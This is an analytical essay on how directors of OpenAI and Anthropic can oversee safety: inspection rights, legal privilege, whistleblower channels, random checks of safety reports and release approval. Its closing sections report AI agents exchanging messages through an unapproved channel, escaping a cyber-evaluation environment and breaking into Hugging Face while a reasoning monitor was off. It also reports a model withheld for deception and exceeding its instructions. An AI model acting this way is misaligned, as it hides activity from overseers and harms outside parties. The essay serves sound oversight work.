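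Directors don't have to give a purpose. This looks deliberate, because Section 9513 of the same code does require one from directors of religious corporations. If a nonprofit refuses a lawful demand, the county's superior court can enforce it under Section 6336. Calling the right "absolute" is a little too strong, however. Birnberg (2023) points out in *Give the Corporate Director a Serpent Deflector* that the matching right for directors of business corporations has exceptions.

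Section 6334 may not help the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. The memorandum with California's attorney general calls it a foreign nonprofit, meaning one formed outside the state. Section 1602, the equivalent for business corporations, expressly covers out-of-state companies with their main executive office in California, which would seem to include both OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic. But either company could argue that the law of the state of incorporation normally governs dealings between a corporation and its directors. A director who needs information quickly would do better to rely on Delaware law than to argue for months about which state's law applies.

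### When a company may withhold legal advice

Many of a lab's most revealing safety documents may pass through its lawyers, who advise on whether the company must report an incident or whether a release would break California's SB-53. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep such advice secret from outsiders. If a chief executive could also use privilege to withhold information from directors, he or she could easily hide awkward discussions from them by copying in a lawyer.

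Delaware doesn't allow this, as Laster held in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group, and his investment firm was its largest stockholder. The other directors worked on a major refinancing without telling him, and when he asked, he was told that nothing was planned. On a Friday in March 2013, the company's lawyer sent him eleven documents, nearly 400 pages, for a vote the next day. Kalisman objected that he had not had proper notice, lost the vote, and sued. The company then refused to let him see its legal advice.

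Laster wrote that a director's right to information is "essentially unfettered" and that a company can't choose which directors receive it. Every director counts as a joint client of the lawyers who advise the corporation. The other side feared that Kalisman would misuse the legal advice, but Laster held that this fear alone didn't justify withholding it, because the company could sue Kalisman if he misused it. Concrete evidence that he planned to do so might have changed the result.

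He recognised three limits on a director's access to legal advice:

- The director may have agreed to less access in advance.
- The board may openly set up a committee without the director, and that committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice confidential, at least as far as its work requires.
- The director and the corporation may have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

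The third limit applied to Kalisman only from the Saturday of the vote, when the other directors openly formed a group without him. Laster refused to set an earlier date because they had misled Kalisman. A company can therefore withhold its lawyers' files from a hostile director, but not for any period when it hid the conflict from that director.

This also matters when the distrusted director is the chief executive. If OpenAI's directors had quietly taken advice from the company's lawyers in October 2023 about dismissing Altman, he could have argued that he was also a client and was entitled to read it. A board that wants confidential advice about its chief executive should form a committee openly, which will alert the chief executive. The board can reduce the alarm by setting up a standing committee of outside directors, with its own lawyers, long before any dispute.

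*In re WeWork Litigation* (Bouchard, 2020) dealt with management's refusal to give directors its communications with the company's lawyers. Two directors of the office-rental company WeWork had sued its biggest backer, SoftBank, on the company's behalf for abandoning a plan to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork's stock. The board then added two temporary directors, who concluded that the first two had no authority to sue. The first two suspected that management, led by a chief executive SoftBank had chosen, had influenced this outcome, so they asked for the communications. Management argued that it was caught between two factions of the board and needed to take advice in private. Bouchard ruled that management could not withhold the company's privileged information from directors on its own authority. He also ordered the chief executive to answer questions under oath.

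Under the WeWork decision, a chief executive needs the board's support to withhold legal advice from a director. That support may be easy to get if most of the board trusts the chief executive, so a lone dissenter who threatens to sue over a release could lose access to advice about that dispute. The dissenter would still have a claim to the test logs, which don't become legal advice just because someone sent them to a lawyer.

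*Kalisman* may also help the bodies that appoint directors. Laster noted that if everyone understands a director to be a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The LTBT's trustees could use this to ask the directors they elected for papers that the trustees couldn't demand themselves. Anthropic could reply that those directors serve the whole company and don't represent the trust. Trustees would be wise to settle the point in writing while relations are good.

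### Private meetings and separate lawyers

Going to court is slow and hostile, so a board also needs ordinary ways to get information. The easiest is to meet without management. If the outside directors do this after every board meeting, nobody can take it as an accusation. At OpenAI, only Altman, the sole director from management, would have to leave the room. At Anthropic, both Dario and Daniela Amodei would have to leave. Daniela chairs the board, so Reed Hastings would be the natural person to lead the discussion in her absence.

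Meetings without the chief executive let directors compare what the chief executive has told each of them separately. These meetings don't give them new information from inside the company, so directors who all rely on the same briefing can agree with each other even if it is wrong.

The directors also need a lawyer who doesn't work for the chief executive. In the WeWork case, the company's outside law firm told the court that it took direction from "the CEO, the chief legal officer". This arrangement is normal and doesn't make the lawyers dishonest, but if a director asks such a firm whether the chief executive may withhold a document, the firm has to advise on someone who instructs it. Separate lawyers can also draft record requests narrowly enough for a judge to enforce them.

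Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that it was unclear whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers. Independent lawyers matter more at OpenAI than at most companies because the Foundation may have to enforce its contracts against the business it controls.

### Direct access to the heads of safety and security

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could meet OpenAI's heads of safety and security on fixed dates, without Altman or anyone who would report back to him. The directors should see each head alone and ask both some of the same questions. They might ask which tests the staff wanted to run but didn't have time for, and whether anyone changed the test report after the staff finished it. Differences between the answers would show the directors where to look in the records.

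People who depend on the chief executive for pay and promotion will be careful about what they say, even in a private meeting. The board can reduce this pressure by requiring the committee's consent before anyone dismisses these two officers or cuts their pay. It should also interview officers who resign, because they have less to lose by speaking frankly. OpenAI's head of safety systems, for example, announced his departure in July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, though the timing doesn't show that the two events were connected.

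Quarterly meetings would have been too slow for that incident. Not For Private Gain recounts from OpenAI's disclosures that on 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the break-in followed. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

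If the head of security had been required to report any unauthorised internet access to the board within a day, the directors could have asked in June why the evaluation was still running. The rule would have to cover every such event, not only those that staff considered important, because staff are unlikely to send the board an urgent report about something that seems harmless. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand what it meant.

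### OpenAI's observer seat and its services agreement

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), observes the commercial company's meetings under paragraph 10 of OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice. But as an observer he can't inspect the company's records under Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, because only directors have that right.

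Kolter can use that right to inspect the Foundation's records, but the company holds most of the test logs, and he and Paul Christiano are only observers there. Altman is a director of the company, so he can inspect its records. OpenAI has therefore given the two directors best placed to understand a safety test fewer statutory rights than Altman, whom they may need to check.

Kolter's position on legal advice is also weaker. He isn't a director of the company, so he can't easily claim to be a joint client of its lawyers. Companies often ask observers to leave when lawyers speak, because an outsider's presence may waive attorney-client privilege. Paragraph 10 entitles him to attend "all" board and committee meetings and lists no exception. The Foundation should settle now whether "all" includes discussions with lawyers, since the dispute would otherwise arise during an emergency.

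Paragraph 13 provides for a services agreement under which the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models, research and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The Foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable, and the company can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. The SSC could use the agreement to get a live connection to the test logs and a few days of an engineer's time to explain them, neither of which an inspection right alone would provide.

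This power belongs to the Foundation's board as a whole. If Kolter asked for more access than the company wanted to give, he would need a majority of his colleagues to agree, and most of them also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published the services agreement, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the company must respond or whether it may limit access to unreleased models.

### Staff who work for the board

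Access to information helps directors little unless they or their staff have time to use it. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its charitable grants but had not yet appointed its own chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of work differently in the Musk trial. He testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He is right that the Foundation doesn't need a second research laboratory. But the attorneys general left a Foundation committee responsible for checking the company's safety reports, which takes much less work than producing them.

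Kolter's own testimony suggests that the SSC can have some effect without a staff. He said the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review of a model, that these requests had delayed releases, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. His testimony is good evidence that the committee asks questions and that the company takes them seriously, but weaker evidence that the answers were complete, because the committee had no known staff of its own to check them.

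Christiano's appointment later in September also met the campaign's demand for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. It gave the Foundation another person who can judge technical evidence, but a director can't replace people who work on the records every day. OpenAI's embedded assessors don't meet that need either, because they don't work for the committee.

A team of only five to ten engineers and investigators could follow the main evaluations, keep copies of the results and brief the directors before each vote. The committee should hire them, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. Engineers borrowed from the company under paragraph 13 would know its systems better, but they would expect to return to managers whose work they had been checking.

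The Foundation can afford this. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and ten people at $2 million each would cost 2% of that. Security and dependence are more serious objections than cost. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model might leak it or have their account hacked, so the team should be able to read the records without being able to copy the model. A team that works among the company's researchers for years may also come to share their assumptions, which is a reason to replace some of its members regularly.

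### Checking safety reports by sample

The board could use a staff like this to check whether the safety reports it receives are true. Suppose a lab produces 50 reports a year, one for each new model or significant update, and a named person signs each one.

The board's staff first list every release, using a source that the people who write the reports don't control, such as server logs showing when customers first used each version. They then check that each release has a signed report. In 2022, this would have let OpenAI's directors check for themselves whether all three GPT-4 enhancements had approval. The check doesn't show whether the reports are true.

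The staff choose some of the reports at random and trace each back to the original evidence. They confirm which version of the model the testers used, compare the reported scores with the logs, and speak to the testers.

Let r be the share of reports that are false. A single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − r, because it lands on a true report. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them all miss is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one false report is therefore:

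1 − (1 − r)^n

If 10% of the reports are false, 22 checks give 1 − 0.9^22, which is about 90%. The number of checks rises quickly when false reports are rarer:

| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The formula treats each check as an independent draw from a very large set of reports. If there are only 50 reports, five of them false, and the staff check 22 different ones, the chance of finding a false one is about 95%, slightly higher than the formula gives. If only one of the 50 is false, the chance falls to 44%. That report might concern the most dangerous model of the year, so the staff should check every report on the highest-risk models and sample only the rest.

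The calculation also assumes that a check always exposes a false report. If the staff recognise only half of the false reports they examine, 22 checks have about a 68% chance of exposing at least one, and the staff need 45 checks to get back to 90%. Missed false reports are a realistic worry because safety tests are hard to interpret.

If 22 checks find no false reports, the directors can be fairly confident that fewer than one report in ten is false, but they can't conclude that every report is true. If a check does find a false report, the author may have made an honest mistake, so the directors still have to ask how it happened.

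The result does not hold if management picks the sample. A chief executive who knows which five reports are false can offer the board 22 of the 45 true ones, leaving no chance of finding a false one. Advance notice can do similar damage by giving someone time to correct the reports the board is about to examine. The board's staff should draw the sample themselves and ask for the evidence the same day.

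Random selection doesn't help if management also writes the underlying record. Someone who can change both the report and the test log can make them agree, and even 200 checks would then find no discrepancy. To prevent this, the testing system can send a copy of each result to the board's staff as soon as the test ends, and keep it where nobody at the company can edit it. Even then, a manager could tell the testers to run an easier test or leave one out. The logs would be accurate but misleading, and the directors would probably find out only if a tester told them.

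## How staff can report safety concerns to the board

Few testers at a large lab know a director well enough to call one about a rigged safety test. In 2023, Murati's evidence about Altman reached OpenAI's board partly through Sutskever, who was a director himself. An ordinary researcher usually has to report concerns to a manager, a compliance officer or an anonymous hotline, and other people then decide whether to tell the board.

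### Where a report goes first

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to give staff "a reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. According to the text on FindLaw, covered employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* gives the examples of a model that could help create bioweapons or one that has evaded its developer's control. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response.

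OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy in the same month. Employees can report suspected misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Compliance team. OpenAI prefers them to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, or they're uncomfortable doing so, they can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages. OpenAI states that it can't see data that would identify an anonymous caller, but it can send the caller questions through the line. If someone reporting a concern gives their name, only people who need to know it should see it.

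The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. The choice matters because the RSO also approves decisions to develop and release models, and may have approved the decision that worries the reporter. Under Anthropic's separate March 2026 staff policy, employees can also ask informally whether something might be a violation. This helps because people are often unsure whether anyone has broken a rule, and asking is less risky than accusing someone.

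### What reaches the directors

At OpenAI, the next step depends on whether Compliance treats the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and update the reporter within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance and technical experts ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. This review won't help much if the reporter believes the people in charge hid a result.

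A breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists "noncompliance" with the framework as a safety concern, but "intentional violations" of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who finds that someone skipped a test seldom knows whether it was deliberate, and it may take an investigation to find out.

Compliance may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the SSC "as appropriate", and it may notify the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct. The policy doesn't require Compliance to tell the directors anything. Officers have a legal duty to report serious problems upward, but the people who read hotline messages usually aren't officers.

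SB-53 partly fills this gap by requiring a large developer to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The wording suggests that the board should receive the reports themselves, though a company might offer a summary. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to these quarterly reports or to the monthly updates. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may provide both in practice, and still rated the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab had published.

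A quarterly report can show directors a pattern, such as repeated complaints about one team. But it is too slow to warn them about a dangerous release, because a concern raised just after one report can take nearly three months to reach them in the next.

Anthropic has promised its directors more than the law requires. It gives them quarterly updates on all reports of noncompliance, including those it couldn't substantiate, so they can ask why staff dismissed one. If it substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. But management investigates the reports itself, and a slow investigation delays the notice. A safer rule would require that any report alleging a serious risk reach directors within a day or two, marked as unverified.

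Anthropic also gives at least 200 employees the unredacted version of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and go to the board. A tester among them can compare the report the directors read with what happened in the lab. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy gave this access to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Directors who doubt the chief executive should find out who picks these employees and whether they include the people who ran the tests.

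### Reports about the chief executive

Under SB-53, the chief executive normally sees the same reports as the directors, because a chief executive is an officer. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. But the exception doesn't forbid anyone from sharing it with them, and it doesn't settle who should investigate.

The exception also depends on what the reporter wrote. If a tester complains that somebody dropped a test, without knowing that the chief executive ordered it, the tester has not accused him, so he would receive the report along with the other recipients.

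OpenAI's policy has no separate route for accusations against the chief executive. Compliance staff check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, but they would have to apply that check to the head of their own company. When the investigation ends, the investigator agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". For a chief executive, that can only sensibly mean the board, though OpenAI hasn't written this down.

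Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires any report about the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to at least one board member. It has no matching rule for the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic could easily extend the rule to him, but it would have to change the wording, because he and his sister Daniela are both on the board and a report about him that went to either of them would comply. The rule should require such reports to go to an independent director, such as Reed Hastings.

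Anthropic briefs the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) regularly on its Risk Reports. The trustees can also ask for an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But the policy gives them no role in handling concerns raised by staff. It would be useful for staff to be able to report to the trustees when they believe the directors ignored a warning, because the trustees can question the directors they elected and eventually replace them.

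Either lab could hire an outside firm to run its hotline and send every report that names the chief executive directly to an independent director and the board's own lawyer. The firm should sort reports by who is accused rather than by how convincing the accusation sounds, so that the board, not the firm, decides which complaints to take seriously.

### Whom the law protects

SB-53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", which AIWI describes as those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that one change to the bill removed contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law covers only people whose employment contracts fall under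 California law, so a researcher in a London office may not be protected.

Other employees in California can still use an older section of the state's labor code, which protects people who report violations of the law, including SB-53. For example, it protects an engineer who works on billing software and reports that the lab broke SB-53 by skipping a test. The protection is much more doubtful if the same engineer reports a belief that a lawful model could help someone make a bioweapon.

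The law also protects only reports made to certain recipients: the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and any covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A board as a whole plainly has authority over staff, but a company could argue that a single director doesn't, because directors act as a body. The claim to authority is weaker still for Zico Kolter, who isn't a director of OpenAI's commercial company, and for Anthropic's trustees. Both labs could reduce the doubt by promising in writing not to retaliate against anyone who takes a safety concern to these people.

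Employees need only an honest belief to use the anonymous channel, but they need "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge deciding whether to block the punishment while the case continues must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from speaking up.

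AIWI notes that under the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, people who report only inside their company still don't get the protection against retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial regulation. To get it, they must also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. Its lead sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

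If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in that Congress. Grassley is a Republican, but the bill also has Democratic sponsors, so the change in control need not end its chances.

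European Union law protects a wider group, which includes contractors, former employees, job applicants and board members, according to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy. They can report to designated national or EU authorities. If they go to the press, the law protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. In the EU, OpenAI also promises not to reveal the identity of anyone who reports a concern without their explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI found no such promise for staff elsewhere.

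### Why staff stay silent

In 2024, OpenAI was still asking departing employees to agree never to criticise it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in company equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

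In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A month later, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

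OpenAI's policy now lets staff report to government agencies, but the company still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets in other ways. A lab has good reason for this rule, since a leaked training method could help a hostile state. But the details that would make a safety warning convincing, such as exactly what a model did in a test, may also be confidential. A board can at least confirm in writing that confidentiality agreements don't restrict what employees tell directors.

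Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement terms, which bar criticism of the company, in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. If an agreement contains such a clause, the employee may disclose that it exists. Anthropic's board could change this policy after consulting the LTBT. SB-53, which is harder to change, bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports.

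Equity can keep people quiet even without a restrictive contract. An employee who holds shares may lose money if a safety report delays a profitable model, and so may the colleagues whose support the employee needs.

Staff also notice what happens to people who speak up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company told him it was firing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had written about security. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi infers that, if this is true, OpenAI's human resources department saw the company's relationship with its own board as hostile. This is one man's account of a private conversation, but employees who hear it may hesitate to write to a director.

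Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive at OpenAI who objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI fired her within weeks, in January 2026. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell who is right. SB-53 might not have protected her, because her concerns may not have involved a catastrophic risk.

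A committee of outside directors could review any plan to dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern. This would protect employees who gave their names, but the committee couldn't protect anonymous reporters without learning who they were.

An anonymous hotline gives little protection to staff in a small team. If four people ran a test, there are only four suspects, and the details that make the report believable may show which of them wrote it. Directors can avoid exposing the reporter by requesting a broader set of records, such as those for every test that staff abandoned that quarter. If the board's own staff already check safety reports at random, one more request for records will attract little attention.

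### Whether internal reporting works

Figures from outside the AI industry suggest that employees often try to report internally. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of recipients of the agency's whistleblower awards had first raised the problem inside their organisation. The SEC pays these awards for information that leads to successful enforcement, so many people with serious and accurate information are willing to try their employer first. The figure can't show how often employers listen, because an employee whose company fixed the problem usually has no reason to contact the SEC.

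AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't establish that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers may report internally. If 95 of every 100 did so, and retaliation were equally likely wherever they reported, internal reporters would make up 95% of the retaliation cases. Comparing the risks would also require the number of people who reported each way and did not face retaliation.

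Directors can gather better evidence about their own lab. AIWI recommends tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied people were with the process after reporting. It also says Anthropic has informally given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some figures on the use of its reporting system.

The number of reports is hard to interpret because a low count may mean that the lab is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. The share of anonymous reports is more useful, because if almost everyone withholds their name, staff probably don't trust the company to protect them. The board can also test the system by arranging for a few employees to submit harmless trial reports and timing how long each takes to reach a director.

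### Grudges and factions

People with a grudge can use these channels too. An employee who missed a promotion could accuse the manager responsible, and executives who want the chief executive's job could send the board repeated complaints. OpenAI's directors ran this risk in 2023 when they relied on Sutskever's memo. OpenAI doesn't protect people who knowingly make false reports, but that rule doesn't stop rivals who sincerely believe their false accusations.

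A staff member's motive for reporting a concern is a poor guide to whether the report is true, since an ambitious rival may be right about a skipped test. Directors should ask what records would exist if the report were accurate, and copy them before anyone named in it can change them. If the complaint is that the chief executive turns colleagues against each other, there may be no such records. Directors then need accounts from several people who have not discussed it with each other, and should count five complaints that all come from one executive as one.

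They should also record what the report alleged, what they checked and what they found, even if they found nothing. A later board can then see that a claim against someone failed, or that three people have made the same unproven claim. A chief executive who is a director may be able to inspect these notes, so the board's outside lawyer should separately hold the name of the person who made the report.

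The directors should let the chief executive reply to a report before they decide anything about him based on it. He may have an innocent explanation, such as a better test that replaced the missing one, and documents to prove it. Once the directors have copies of the records, they have less reason for the secrecy that Sutskever wanted in 2023, and they can tell the chief executive about the allegation without saying who reported it.

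## Board control over releases and changes to safety rules

A tester's complaint about a missing test is most useful while the directors can still hold the model back. A committee of OpenAI's directors can stop a release, but Anthropic's directors usually learn of a release decision after management has made it.

### How a release reaches OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's staff first test a new model for dangerous abilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group then works out how the model could cause severe harm, whether it has crossed a risk threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Sam Altman or a designated alternative decides whether to release the model, subject to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

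OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Department of Justice sets out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under paragraph 9, the SSC oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. Under paragraph 11, it can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the risk thresholds would permit that release. Its members may consider only the mission when they use these powers.

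An approval right and a power to halt differ most when the directors do nothing. If the company needs the committee's approval, management has to bring each model to the directors and can't release it until they agree. If the committee can only halt releases, a model goes out unless the directors learn of it in time and object. The memorandum doesn't define "effective", except that the right should match OpenAI's practice before the restructuring. Kolter testified in the Musk trial about a "final review" of models, which suggests management does bring them to the committee before release.

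A contract between the Foundation and the company should set out the details. The committee needs that contract because it is a Foundation committee and the company's engineers don't answer to it. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendments to California's attorney general, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had revealed nothing about the contract's terms.

However the approval right works, the committee depends on management for information at every stage.

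| Stage | Who acts | What the SSC needs management to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Research and safety staff | Which tests they ran or dropped, and on which version of the model |
| Risk assessment | Safety Advisory Group | Whether the model crossed a threshold, and whether anyone in the group disagreed |
| Decision | Altman or his alternative | That a release is coming, and whether he followed the group's advice |
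| Committee review | SSC | What the papers leave out |
| Release | Engineers | Whether customers are getting the version the SSC reviewed, with the safeguards it required |

The risk assessment probably matters most. If the Safety Advisory Group places a model just below a threshold, the release looks routine, and the directors have little reason to use their power to halt it unless someone tells them the decision was close. The group could send its recommendation, with any dissents, to the SSC and Altman at the same time. This would take almost no extra work, and the directors would see every case in which he didn't follow the advice.

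Management could treat a new feature for an existing model as an ordinary product update and not submit it to the committee. The disputed GPT-4 approvals in 2022 concerned enhancements of this kind, so the committee should see a list of every planned release, including those that management considers harmless.

### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more data had also caused delays.

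Kolter said management agreed to every request, so his testimony doesn't show what would happen if Altman refused one. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he also didn't name the models or explain what changed during the delays. A delay could mean a week spent finishing a test or three months spent building a new safeguard.

The number of delays is also a poor measure of the committee's strength. A committee that rarely delays a release may be weak, or management may have learned to bring it only models that are ready. Kolter could publish more informative figures, such as how often a review led to a new test or a stronger safeguard, without revealing secrets about the models.

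In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing as it prepared for its Astra model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework didn't specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that threshold. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, OpenAI still hadn't added them when it designated Astra as Critical. The campaign complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection against theft of the model.

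Companies have a reasonable argument for waiting, because they know more about which safeguards will work once they can study the model. But a director reviewing Astra had no written standard to compare the safeguards with, and so relied more on management's opinion that they were sufficient. Paragraph 11 is particularly useful here because the committee can halt a release without showing that anyone has broken a rule.

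CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI released Astra in September and then decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

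In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. Oversight by the SSC doesn't resolve that objection, because the SSC is part of the same organisation.

Neither Astra decision is evidence of the SSC's strength unless the committee's role in it is known. The committee could have ordered the pause or cancellation, the safety staff could have recommended it, or Altman could have chosen it himself. If Altman did choose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, directors who doubt him should give that some weight, because he gave up a product and let his staff publish an unflattering reason.

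### Anthropic's directors hear afterwards

Anthropic's current safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), leaves release decisions to management. Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it.

Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the RSO then approve the report and promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), together with their decisions and the internal feedback. The feedback helps a distrustful board because directors can read the staff's criticisms as well as management's conclusions, though only after Amodei and the RSO have made their decisions.

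Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed, its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish a separate analysis, but doesn't require it to show the directors that analysis beforehand. Between reports, the board therefore depends on the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer to tell it that a release is coming, how much more capable the model is, and whether any safeguards have changed.

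The board and the LTBT must themselves approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already create much of it. Anthropic has good reason to want a second opinion on this argument, since any lab could use it to justify almost any release.

The RSO's duties include interpreting the policy, so in practice a member of management may decide whether the argument about competitors played a "major" role, and therefore whether the directors get a vote. The directors could test this by asking Amodei whether he would still release the model if no competitor had anything similar. If he says no, the argument clearly mattered, and the board should insist on voting.

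The Responsible Scaling Policy refers to the board only as a whole and gives no role to its committee on safety and risk. The board can delegate powers to a committee separately, so the committee's two members, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, may have authority that the policy doesn't mention.

If the board wanted a counterpart to OpenAI's SSC, it could authorize these two directors, both chosen by the LTBT, to delay a model's release for, say, two weeks while the full board considered it. Without that authority, they would need a board majority to stop a release.

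### What the Hugging Face incident showed

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Not For Private Gain compiled the following dates from OpenAI's statements and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. A team noticed such messages that month but didn't understand what they meant. |
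| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it need not stop. |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. |
| Weekend of 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. |

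OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI has monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but acknowledged that the software "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Not For Private Gain leaves open whether anyone warned the SSC and whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident, but that doesn't show what role the committee had beforehand. OpenAI should publish the date the committee first heard of each event.

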